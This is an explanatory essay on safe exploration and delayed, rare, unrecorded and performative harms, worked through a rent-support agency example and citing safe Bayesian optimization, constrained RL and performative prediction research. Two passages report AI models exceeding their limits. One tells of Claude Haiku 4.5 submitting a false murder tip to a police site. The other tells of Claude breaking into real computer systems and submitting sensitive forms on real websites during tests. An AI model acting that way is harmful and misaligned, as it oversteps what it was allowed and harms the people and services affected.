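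Each function in the family has a norm, a number that is larger when the function's swings are larger or more abrupt. Suppose the outcome is +1 at one setting and −1 at another. If the two settings are far apart, the simplest function that fits has a norm of about 1.4. If they are half a length scale apart, it has a norm of about 4.1. With this kernel, a function's slope can't exceed its norm divided by ℓ.

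SafeOpt's proof needs an upper bound B on this norm. In modern versions, the confidence bounds extend at least B standard deviations to either side of the prediction, plus an allowance for noise. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that engineers can't currently derive such a bound from what they usually know about a system. A caseworker might be able to guess how much harm a £10 cut would do, but not the norm of the welfare function.

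### Testing the customary shortcut

Programmers usually avoid the problem by fixing the width at 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations. The safety theorem then no longer applies, and Fiedler, Menn and colleagues measured the consequences in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*.

They first generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function they simulated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and drew bounds two standard deviations wide on each side. They counted a failure if the true function left the bounds anywhere. On average, the bounds failed for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest possible for that average, so the bounds must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for many others. An experimenter with one unknown function can't tell which kind it is.

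They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, with the same shortcut and a slightly cautious value of L. It tested an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. This function had the worst result of the 100, and the average across them was 3.95% of runs. But SafeOpt is meant for cases where a single violation is very harmful, and its guarantee is supposed to hold for every function that meets its assumptions.

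With proper bounds and the true norm of 10, the algorithm never violated safety. With an assumed norm of 2.5, it violated safety in 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the same function, although the permitted chance of failure was 1%.

Safety also depends on the model's length scale. In another test, the researchers set it to four times its true value, which made the modeled function change more slowly than the real one. On some functions, roughly one run in ten then violated safety constraints. Using a different type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) mentions an earlier report of safety violations that also came from wrong model settings.

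### Why a very cautious number is no cure

The agency could pick a value of B that is almost certainly too high. The same experiments show what this costs. Performance here is the share of the distance from the safety threshold to the best possible value that the algorithm's final choice achieved:

| Bounds used | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation (average) | Runs with a violation (worst function) | Final performance |
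|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 standard deviations | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

When the norm was set to twice its correct value, more than two thirds of the runs stopped before they began. Even with the correct norm, almost a third never started, so part of the perfect safety record came from runs that tried nothing new. A cautious value is also hard to identify, because few people can tell whether a norm of 20 is large for their problem.

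A very high L has the same effect. The current scheme is 0.05 above the welfare threshold, so an L of 0.005 would let the agency change the payment by just £10. If L is above 0.05, the agency can't certify even a one-pound change, so it will keep paying £500 forever.

### Safety from a smoothness limit alone

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues propose an algorithm that doesn't need the norm for safety. Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO) certifies a new setting x′ if

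y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

LoSBO uses SafeOpt's rule but replaces the lower confidence bound with y − E, where y is the measured result at a setting x already tried and E is the largest possible measurement error. If E and the Lipschitz constant L are right, every setting the algorithm tests is certain to be safe. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose which of the safe settings to try next, so a bad model can waste trials but doesn't affect safety.

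With an E of 0.02, LoSBO would certify payments up to £610 after the agency's result of 0.63 at £550, as SafeOpt did. With an L of 0.002, it would certify payments only up to £580.

On the same 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations and a final performance of 90.90%, and only 0.018% of its runs failed to start. It did better than SafeOpt given the correct norm because it could choose its tests using narrow, optimistic bounds without risking safety. But the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which no real experimenter could do. They also have no proof that LoSBO explores well, and they suspect that it doesn't on some unusual functions.

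An absolute limit on measurement error is reasonable for many sensors, but the agency doesn't have one, because all 1,000 households in a trial could have a bad month by coincidence. The agency would have to use a limit that holds with high probability, so LoSBO's guarantee would also hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

The norm is also harder to replace when actions have consequences over many steps. Vignola and colleagues considered using Lipschitz constants instead in their method for growing a set of safe policies. They found that the data needed would grow exponentially with episode length, because small errors in predicting one step can grow at the next. For example, an error that grows by 20% a month is almost nine times as large after a year.

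### Estimating the norm from data

Another fix keeps the norm but estimates it during the experiment. Data alone can only give a minimum for the norm. Suppose average welfare is 0.60 at £500, 0.615 at £525 and 0.63 at £550. A straight line fits these results, but so does a curve that dips to 0.50 at £540 and has a much larger norm. Any upper estimate therefore needs an assumption about welfare between and beyond the tested settings.

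In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) make this assumption by generating random functions that agree with the results so far. Their algorithm checks that a neural network's estimate of the norm is at least the average norm of these functions plus a margin for sampling error. If the estimate never passes the check, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor. In one example with a true norm of 1, the minimum passing estimate fell from 5.71 after 5 results to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50, so the algorithm starts out cautious and becomes less cautious as results accumulate.

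In one simulation, PACSBO and SafeOpt both started with too small a norm, which meant treating the function as smoother than it was. SafeOpt kept its norm at 0.4, when the true value was 2, and tested unsafe settings. PACSBO corrected its estimate and stayed safe. PACSBO also had no failures in a short experiment on a real pendulum. The guarantee for its estimate requires the random functions to have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. This can fail if the true norm is very large, there are few results, and the designer has made the random functions too smooth. The paper also doesn't prove that the whole algorithm is safe.

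Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) supply that proof in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*. They also estimate separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, because a function may be much rougher in unsafe regions that the agent never enters. The estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions. The algorithm stayed safe in six simulated control tasks and in 30 trials on a real pendulum. In the simulations, SafeOpt with a low guess for the norm often violated safety.

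Their proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. They acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption about nature. The 200 test functions were themselves random sums of bumps, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of functions. Even when the assumption holds, the settings used in the experiments guarantee a safe run with a probability of only about 89% (0.9 × 0.99).

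A newer method relies less on invented functions. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, measure a function on finer and finer grids and calculate the smallest norm that fits each set of results. If the function is smooth enough, theory predicts how this minimum approaches the true norm, so they can estimate the true norm by extrapolating. In 16 cases where they knew the true norm, their estimated upper bound was at least that high in 15 and less than 0.01% too low in the other. But the method needs exact measurements, up to 513 for a function of one variable, and every setting on the grid has to be safe to test. It would suit a detailed simulator of the rent scheme, if the agency had one.

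### Noise the agency hasn't seen

The agency can use its records to estimate the noise under its current scheme. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 1,000 independent households has a standard error of about 0.006, and three standard errors give the margin of 0.02 used above. But a cold winter or a sudden rise in rents affects all the households, so a larger trial doesn't average it out. The agency can remove most of this shared noise by comparing households on each new version with households on the current scheme in the same month.

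The noise may also differ between versions. For example, paying every three months instead of monthly could make bad months much worse for a few households. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, note that most safe algorithms assume that extreme errors are very rare and that the noise is the same at every setting. Their algorithm drops both assumptions. It draws many random errors from a model of the noise and uses the largest as its limit. With one measured outcome, about 500 draws are enough in the first round for 99% confidence that a new error has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the limit. The designer must still know the norm and be able to simulate the noise at each setting, but the agency has no data on the noise of a version it has never run.

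### Are social responses smooth?

All these repairs except the last depend directly on how quickly the outcome can change, and the last still needs the norm. In some systems, a tiny change makes an enormous difference. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a controlled system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a number a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a = 0.9999 and grows to about 22,000 if a = 1.0001.

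Debt can behave similarly. Suppose a household is £500 in arrears and its landlord adds a 2% charge each month, starting at £10. If the household can pay £11 a month, it clears the arrears in about ten years. If it can pay only £9, the arrears almost double in that time and keep growing. After a one-month trial, the two balances would differ by £2.

Benefit rules can create sharper breaks. Suppose every household loses another benefit entirely once its rent support passes £530, and the loss lowers its welfare score by 0.12. Average welfare then falls by 0.12 between one penny and the next, so no finite L is correct. Even if the agency spread the fall over a whole pound, L would have to be 0.12, and the margin of 0.05 would allow a change of only 41 pence.

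An average over many households can be smooth even when each household faces a sudden loss. If households' other incomes vary, they may lose the benefit at different payment levels. If these cut-offs are spread evenly from £530 to £630, each extra pound in that range lowers average welfare by only 0.0012 through this effect, and the agency could use a modest L. But the limit would protect only the average, and each household that crossed its own cut-off would still lose 0.12.

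Averaging doesn't help when people respond to one another. In a bank run, each withdrawal gives other depositors a reason to withdraw, so a small shock can empty a bank that would otherwise have survived. Similarly, if landlords leave the scheme because other landlords are leaving, a small change in the payment could lead many of them to leave.

One way to allow for breaks is to put them in the model. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* draws random functions that may contain sudden jumps and uses the highest and lowest values at each setting as bounds. For 100 payment levels and two outcomes, the method would need about 9,000 random functions to get 95% bounds with 99% confidence. The bounds are valid only if the true function comes from the same distribution as the random ones. If the agency's model made a fall of 0.10 reasonably likely anywhere,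 the lower bound would be under 0.55 at every untested payment, and the agency couldn't start unless it knew roughly where the jumps were.

Versions that differ in kind pose a more basic difficulty. The difference between paying the landlord and paying the tenant can't be measured in pounds, so L has no meaning until someone chooses another measure of distance.

### What prior evidence can supply

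Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest that engineers can get a smoothness limit from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. The agency has no equally reliable theory of how tenants and landlords behave, but it has written rules and records.

The agency can find the cut-offs for other benefits in their rules, calculate which payments would take a household past one, and exclude those payments for that household. It then needs a smoothness limit only for the range between cut-offs, where a modest limit is more plausible. If the payment rose from £450 to £500 a few years ago, the agency also has records of welfare at both amounts, although rents and wages may have changed at the same time.

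Sometimes the agency can limit the harm by counting households. Suppose landlords may start eviction proceedings when arrears reach £1,000, and 40 of the 10,000 households owe between £975 and £1,000. If the agency cuts the payment by £25 for one month, and households put as much of their own money towards rent as before, at most 40 more households can reach £1,000. Even if all 40 lost their homes, evictions would rise from 200 to 240, still below 250. This argument doesn't require a norm or a smoothness limit for the whole range of payments, but the agency would have to count again before a second month of cuts, because other households will have moved closer to £1,000.

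The count would be wrong if landlords reacted to the cut, for example by starting proceedings against tenants they would otherwise have left alone. The agency could check for this in its records of earlier cuts, or in the records of a city with similar landlords. It would have no count to use for a first trial of paying every landlord directly.

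## What if harm is late, rare or unmeasured?

So far, the agency has relied on an eviction count that arrives at the end of each month, is large enough to show a change, and is complete. But a real harm may appear a year after the payment that caused it, happen to one household in 100,000, or never reach the agency's records.

### Harm that appears a year later

Suppose a new version leads some tenants to run down their savings, and the resulting evictions come twelve months after each payment. If all 10,000 households are on it, the agency makes 10,000 × 12 = 120,000 monthly payments before the first warning. In general, exposure before the first warning is about the enrolment rate times the delay. If one payment in 100 eventually leads to an eviction, ending the trial at that point won't prevent about 1,200 evictions. An agent that treats the missing evictions as zeros will also conclude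 that the version is safe.

A loss budget works better with late results, provided the agent counts every unscored trial as a total loss. The agency's budget allowed 1,000 worst-case trials a month. If welfare scores came a year late, the agent would have to stay at that rate for the first year instead of starting to expand after a month. It would learn more slowly but stay within its budget.

Theorists usually measure the effect of delay in regret. Joulani, György and Szepesvári proved in 2013 that late feedback only adds to regret if each option has a fixed average reward, but multiplies it if rewards are adversarial. In the first case, the addition depends on how many results are outstanding. With 120,000 outstanding and a version that averages 0.04 less than the best one, it is roughly 4,800 welfare points, however long the experiment runs. Averaged over enough years, that is negligible.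 Averaging is harder to justify for the 1,200 evictions, because a good year later doesn't give those households their homes back.

### Exposure against detection time

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, measure exposure as the number of times an agent uses an unsafe option, whether or not damage follows. If no damage is acceptable, their agent drops an option the first time it causes damage. An option that causes damage with probability μ lasts 1/μ trials on average, or 500 trials if it harms 1 household in 500. Total expected exposure stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs, and the agent never drops a harmless option.

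The agency can't drop a version at the first eviction, since even the current scheme has 200 a month. For limits above zero, Castellano and colleagues use a sequential test. After each result, the test compares how well two rates explain the data, and stops when the evidence for the higher rate is strong enough. If the agency wants to catch any version above 2.5%, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly dropping one at 2.0%, their formula shows that catching a bad version would take at most about 5,070 household-months on average.

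That figure assumes immediate results. If the test needs N results, the agency enrols r households a month, and each result takes D months to arrive, then

time to a decision = N/r + D

exposure by then = N + rD.

For a version just above 2.5% and a delay of twelve months, this gives:

| Enrolment | Months to a decision | Household-months of exposure | Evictions beyond the current scheme's rate |
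|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 a month | 12.5 | 125,000 | 625 |
| 1,000 a month | 17 | 17,000 | 85 |
| 100 a month | 63 | 6,300 | 31 |
| 5,070 in one month, then a pause | 13 | 5,070 | 25 |

Cutting enrolment from 10,000 to 1,000 is worthwhile, because it avoids 540 evictions and delays the decision by less than five months. The next cut avoids only 54 more and adds almost four years. A waiting period does better than either cut, but it has drawbacks that the table leaves out. All the households go through the same month, so one cold winter could distort the result. They also spend only a month on the new version, so the trial can't show the effects of a full year. And if 5,070 results aren't enough to decide, the agency has to enrol another group and wait another year.

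Delay is also costly in an MDP, where an action may do damage only several steps later. Castellano and colleagues call the longest such wait the lag, L. For an agent that can sample any action in any state, they prove that the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe action is at most

(L + 1) · |S||A|/ρ · log(|S||A| + 1),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and ρ is a lower limit on every transition probability that isn't zero. With 300 household states, four versions and a ρ of 1%, the bound is about 850,000 samples if damage is immediate and 11 million if the lag is twelve months. They acknowledge that the bound is loose. It also counts an action as unsafe if it could ever lead to damage whatever the agent does next, which is too strict for a rent scheme.

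Sometimes harm happens immediately but nobody notices it until later. On 18 July 2026, during a test on randomly selected web pages, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the incident only on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay they called "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026).

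### Harm too rare for a trial to reveal

Now suppose the agency worries that a new version might lead to deaths, for example among tenants who end up sleeping rough. If each case carries an independent risk p, the chance of seeing no deaths in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

n · log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 harmless cases, the risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. To show a risk below 1 in 100,000, the agency needs about 300,000 household-months without a death, or two and a half years with every household on the new version.

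Even a safe version would often fail this test. If the true risk is 1 in 200,000, half the permitted level, the agency should expect 1.5 deaths in 300,000 cases and has only a 22% chance of seeing none. A single death raises the number of cases needed to about 474,000.

Some deaths also occur under the current scheme, so the agency may want to know whether the new version causes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 100,000, it would need roughly 1.9 million household-months on each scheme. That is about 31 years of its entire caseload.

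The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. If the new version is dangerous only in a recession, 300,000 cases from a period of growth provide almost no evidence about that danger. For very rare harms, then, the agency has to rely mainly on knowing how the harm would happen, such as which tenants could become homeless and what would prevent that.

### Learning from verdicts on whole cases

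Some harms can be seen only by reading a whole case file. A caseworker might review a year of decisions and judge that the agency had treated the household unacceptably, but be unable to say which month's decision was at fault. Two recent methods turn such judgments into the monthly cost signal that a CMDP needs.

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), the evaluator marks a stretch of behaviour as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe moment. The algorithm, RLSF, gives every moment the same label as its stretch, then treats a type of moment as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones. If "has an eviction notice" appeared in 90 unacceptable files and 10 acceptable ones, RLSF would count it as a harm. It would also count calls to an advice line as a harm if they appeared in 60 unacceptable files and 40 acceptable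 ones, although such calls are only a sign of trouble.

This error is on the cautious side. With enough verdicts on every type of moment, the learned cost is never lower than the true cost, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The guarantee doesn't cover situations missing from the files or harms the evaluator overlooks. Raising the limit to offset the excess caution improved reward in one test, but raising it by more than the error loses the guarantee.

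RLSF collects verdicts only on behaviour that contains enough unfamiliar states, about 1,950 verdicts in one comparison. In seven of 11 simulated tasks, it came within about 80% of the best run of a method given the true cost. A program with access to the true cost supplied all the verdicts, and Chirra and colleagues note that human feedback would be noisier. In their driving tasks, the evaluator had to judge single moments, because an untrained driver drove so badly that every longer stretch would have been judged unsafe.

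RLSF requires a known limit on harm. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) drops that requirement. A neural network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted chance that the case is still acceptable. If four months have factors of 0.99, 0.99, 0.50 and 0.98, the product is 0.48, mostly because of the third month. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, so the four costs are 0.01, 0.01, 0.69 and 0.02. To make at least 90% of cases acceptable, the agent keeps the average total cost per case below −log 0.9, or about 0.105. An ordinary CMDP algorithm can enforce this limit, which is slightly stricter than the 90% target if the network's predictions are right.

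TraCeS kept the average true cost under the hidden limit in all eight tasks that Low and colleagues report in most detail, using about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs per task. A simpler method that also knew neither the cost nor the limit used 6,000 to 12,000 labels and exceeded the limit in five of the eight. Staying under the limit meant less reward for TraCeS in several tasks. In a small test with a human judge, 100 labelled runs were enough for TraCeS to beat both RLSF and the simpler method, but the judge only had to say whether a simulated robot had fallen over.

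Neither method helps much with very rare harm, because both learn from examples of it. If a harm occurs in 1 case in 100,000, 5,000 labelled files have a 95% chance of containing no examples.

### Harm that nobody records

A CMDP limits only the cost signal it is given. Suppose the agency counts evictions from court records, which omit tenants who leave because their landlord threatens to go to court. One new version offers a moving grant to any household two months behind on rent:

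| | Court evictions | Departures under threat | Homes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current scheme | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Moving grants | 120 | 300 | 420 |

The missing records hide the harm, so the agent sees the eviction rate fall from 2.0% to 1.2%. Under the rule that Zuo and Stradi analysed, a safer baseline allows more trials, so moving everyone to the new version would let the agency put about 131 households on a completely untested scheme, up from 51.

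An agent can end up favoring unrecorded harm without intending to. Suppose 20 versions each cause 300 households to lose their homes but differ in how many of those losses reach a court. The version with the fewest recorded evictions must also have the most unrecorded ones, and an agent that looks for low recorded harm will find it. The more versions the agent can search, the larger the gap between recorded and actual harm is likely to be.

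### The heart drugs that passed their test

Surrogates can fail in a similar way. A surrogate is a quick measurement used in place of a slow or rare outcome, such as arrears in place of evictions. The best-known warning about surrogates comes from medicine.

Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die. They prescribed several drugs that suppressed these beats, believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. Its investigators first gave patients a drug openly to check whether it suppressed the extra beats. For the main comparison, they randomly assigned the patients who responded to either stay on a drug or get a placebo.

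The drugs had worked in these patients, as judged by the surrogate, before the comparison began. But two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths. Results published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991 showed that after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The investigators had already stopped giving both drugs in 1989.

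The extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. The drugs could also provoke fatal rhythms. A surrogate can therefore predict an outcome well among untreated people and still mislead about a treatment that affects the outcome by another route. An agent whose cost signal was the number of extra beats would have kept all these patients on the drug. CAST found the harm because it counted deaths and compared them with deaths in a placebo group.

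### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A surrogate is safe to use if the treatment affects the final outcome only through the surrogate. Several early measurements together are more likely to meet this condition than one. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) use old records to predict the late outcome from these measurements, then apply the same prediction to both groups in a new trial.

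Suppose the agency's records link arrears in month three to the chance of eviction in month twelve:

| Arrears in month three | Chance of eviction in month twelve | Households on the current scheme | Households on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 80% | 84% |
| One month | 3% | 15% | 12% |
| Two months or more | 15% | 5% | 4% |

The index predicts a rate of 2.0% under the current scheme and 1.8% under the new version, nine months before anyone could observe either. But suppose the new version also uses up tenants' savings, so that a household two months behind now has a 25% chance of eviction. The true rate would then be 2.2%, and the agency would have approved a version that does harm. Adding savings to the index would fix this particular error, but only if the agency thought to do so and had records of savings.

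Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training experiment in California. Using employment data from the first year and a half, they could estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full data. This is encouraging, but their early and late outcomes were both employment, while arrears and evictions are less alike. The agency could use an index to stop bad trials early, where a mistake only means a lost opportunity, and still wait for data on actual evictions before moving everyone to a new version.

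### Lending rules that backfired later

A rule can also meet its constraint when a decision is made and do harm later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that lends to two groups, one of them disadvantaged. Borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. The bank sets a minimum score for each group to maximise profit under one of three conditions: no further constraint, equal lending rates for both groups, or equal lending rates among people who would repay.

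Suppose repaying adds 75 points to a score and defaulting takes away 150. A loan then raises a person's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it needs a chance of at least 80%. Now take 100 people from the disadvantaged group: 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the likeliest payers first:

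| Loans | Average change in score across all 100 people |
|---|---|
| 20 (the bank's choice) | +10.5 |
| 40 | +12.0 |
| 80 | −3.0 |

Some extra lending helps the group, because the bank is stricter than the borrowers' own interests require. But if the other group is much larger and 80% of its members get loans, a rule that the bank must approve both groups at equal rates pushes it towards the last row, where the people the rule was meant to protect end up worse off on average.

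Liu and colleagues prove that both fairness rules can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. In some cases, equal lending rates cause a decline but equal rates among those who would repay do not. Under a mild assumption, which this example meets, profit maximisation alone never causes a decline. Their experiments with credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory. They also found that fairness rules do harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay.

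Their model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal has no effect on a person's score, so it is a poor argument against fairness rules in general. Newer work shows that the delayed effects can go the other way. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending policies that give different weights to fairness, judging each by the population it produces. It looks at rules that never lower either group's acceptance rate. Suppose that lending to disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point leaves them in a state that costs the bank less than if it had refused them. Then some fairer policy is better for at least one side, and worse for neither, than any policy that gives fairness only a small weight.

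Valdrighi and colleagues also describe how the bank could misread its own figures. If it measures its loss by how often it wrongly accepts or rejects someone, the loss can fall because applicants have become less creditworthy and are therefore easier to reject correctly. The rent agency could make the same mistake if it judged its agent by how well the agent predicted evictions.

### Wider monitoring and audits

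The agency could add measures such as hospital visits, school absences and moves out of the city. Each new measure catches a harm the others miss, but it also adds a chance of error. With 20 measures, keeping the overall chance of error at 5% turns the rule of three into roughly a rule of six, which doubles the number of harmless cases needed.

An audit instead examines a few cases closely. If the agency interviewed a random 1,000 households from each scheme, it would expect to find about 10 that left under threat in the current scheme and 30 in the scheme with moving grants, enough to show the difference in the table above. The interviewers would have to trace tenants who had already left, since a sample of current recipients would miss the people who lost their homes.

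Random samples are of little use for finding rare events, so auditors search for them instead, but a search can miss whole groups of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The scan found three incidents, but it had left out some transcripts of tests with internet access. The company discovered the missing transcripts in August and found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used an automatic filter to select 9.2 million, and had Claude review those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

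That result did not rule out milder cases. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed several, including some in which Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Similarly, a housing auditor who searched only for illegal evictions could find none while hundreds of tenants were leaving under threat.

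## What if people change their behaviour in response to the agent?

Tenants and landlords may change what they do once the agent changes the scheme, so the agency could draw the wrong conclusions from its data even if it recorded every harm on time. For example, if the agency offers a moving grant to every household with an eviction notice, some landlords and tenants may agree on a notice they would otherwise have avoided.

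Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. Such a prediction can help make itself true or false, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then makes the model look right. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange extra care that prevents this, and the model looks wrong although it was useful.

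### Stable and optimal settings

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with settings θ. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss on data from D. A stable setting is the best one for the data it produces:

θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)).

An optimal setting has the lowest loss once people's response counts too:

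θ_O minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)).

Suppose the agency chooses a monthly payment θ. The rent gap is the part of the rent that a household can't afford. Landlords raise rents by 60p for every extra pound of support, so the average gap is 200 + 0.6θ. The agency's loss is

½(gap − payment)² + 20 × payment,

where the second term stands for the cost to its budget. If the agency takes rents as given, an extra pound is worth paying as long as households are more than £20 short. It settles at a payment of £450, where the gap is £470. This payment is stable.

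But once rents respond, an extra pound reduces the shortfall by only 40p, so it is worth paying only while the shortfall is above £50. The optimal payment is therefore £375, where the gap is £425, and the loss falls from 9,200 to 8,750. This payment is optimal only in the sense that it minimises this loss. Tenants end up £30 a month worse off, and the gain goes to the budget.

The agency cannot tell from its data at £450 that £375 would be better. At the rents tenants pay under £450, a cut to £375 would leave them £95 short and raise the loss to about 12,000. The improvement comes entirely from pushing rents down, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, as opposed to learning. To discover the improvement, the agency would have to leave tenants £95 short until landlords lowered rents.

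Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that deploying a setting once is enough to check whether it is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every other setting.

### When repeated retraining settles

The usual remedy for outdated data is to collect new data and refit the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues on when this converges to a single stable setting. The condition is

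ε < m/β.

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most the data can move on average for each unit of change in the setting. The curvature m measures how sharply the loss rises as the setting moves away from its best value, and β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. So people's response has to be weak relative to the curvature.

In the rent example, m and β are both 1, so retraining converges if landlords raise rents by less than a pound for each extra pound of support. Now suppose they raise rents by £1.20 instead, and the gap is 1.2θ − 70, which keeps £450 as the stable payment. Starting from £500, the agency would set these payments:

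| Retraining round | Rents rise by 60p per pound | Rents rise by £1.20 per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Start | £500 | £500 |
| 1 | £480 | £510 |
| 2 | £468 | £522 |
| 3 | £461 | £536 |
| 12 | £450 | £896 |

In the first case, the distance from £450 shrinks by 40% each round. In the second, it grows by 20%, even though every new payment is the best choice given the latest data.

### Can a forecast allow for its own effects?

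The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would act on them and change the result. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on it. Suppose the share of landlords who leave the scheme is 10% plus half of whatever share the agency forecasts. If the agency forecasts 10%, then 15% leave, but if it forecasts 20%, the forecast comes true. Any continuous response allows at least one accurate forecast, because a graph of outcomes against forecasts must cross the line where the two are equal.

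In 1976, Robert Lucas raised a related objection to how economists evaluate policy. People's decisions depend partly on the policy they expect, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. The agency's records, for example, show how often households fall into arrears when landlords are used to the current scheme. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a self-consistent forecast exists, but the agency still can't calculate the 20% without knowing how landlords respond.

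*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can find such predictions efficiently by making forecasts and observing the results, even if people's response is discontinuous. But these predictions can be very poor even though they are accurate. Suppose landlords leave half the time if the agency publicly gives them a 50% chance of leaving, and stay if it gives them a 0% chance. Both forecasts are accurate, but with the first, the agency can't tell which landlords will leave, and it loses half of them.

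### When rewards and transitions depend on the policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended these ideas to MDPs. In their setting, each policy produces its own rewards and transition probabilities. A stable policy is the best one in the environment it produces, and an optimal policy has the highest value after the environment has responded to it.

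They give an example with one state and two actions. If the agent takes the first action with probability θ, that action earns ½ − εθ and the second earns ½ + εθ. The first action could be inspecting a home, since occasional inspections encourage landlords to look after the homes that nobody inspects. With ε = 0.2 and a quarter of homes inspected, inspected homes score 0.45, the others score 0.55, and the average is 0.525. An agent that takes these scores as given will stop inspecting, because uninspected homes do better. This new policy is stable, but all homes then score 0.50, which is below the earlier average.

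Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the environment changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in how often the agent takes each action in each state. The agent also has to subtract a penalty, (λ/2)‖d‖², where d lists those frequencies. This favours policies that spread households evenly over states and actions. The theorem requires

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴,

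where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of rewards and transitions. With 300 household states, a γ of 0.99, an ε_p of 0.01 and fixed rewards, λ must be above 90 trillion. Total welfare can't exceed 100, so the policy that retraining settles on would practically ignore it. Retraining may converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

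People also take time to respond. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by making each round's environment depend on both the new policy and the previous environment. It assumes the past's influence fades, so the environment settles if the agent keeps the same policy for long enough. Retraining every round still converges with a large enough penalty, but more slowly when the past matters more. Raising the past's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the paper's bound on the number of retrainings by about 5.6.

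An agent can instead keep each policy for several rounds before retraining. Rank and colleagues propose a version that combines data from several deployments, and it converged significantly faster in their simulations.

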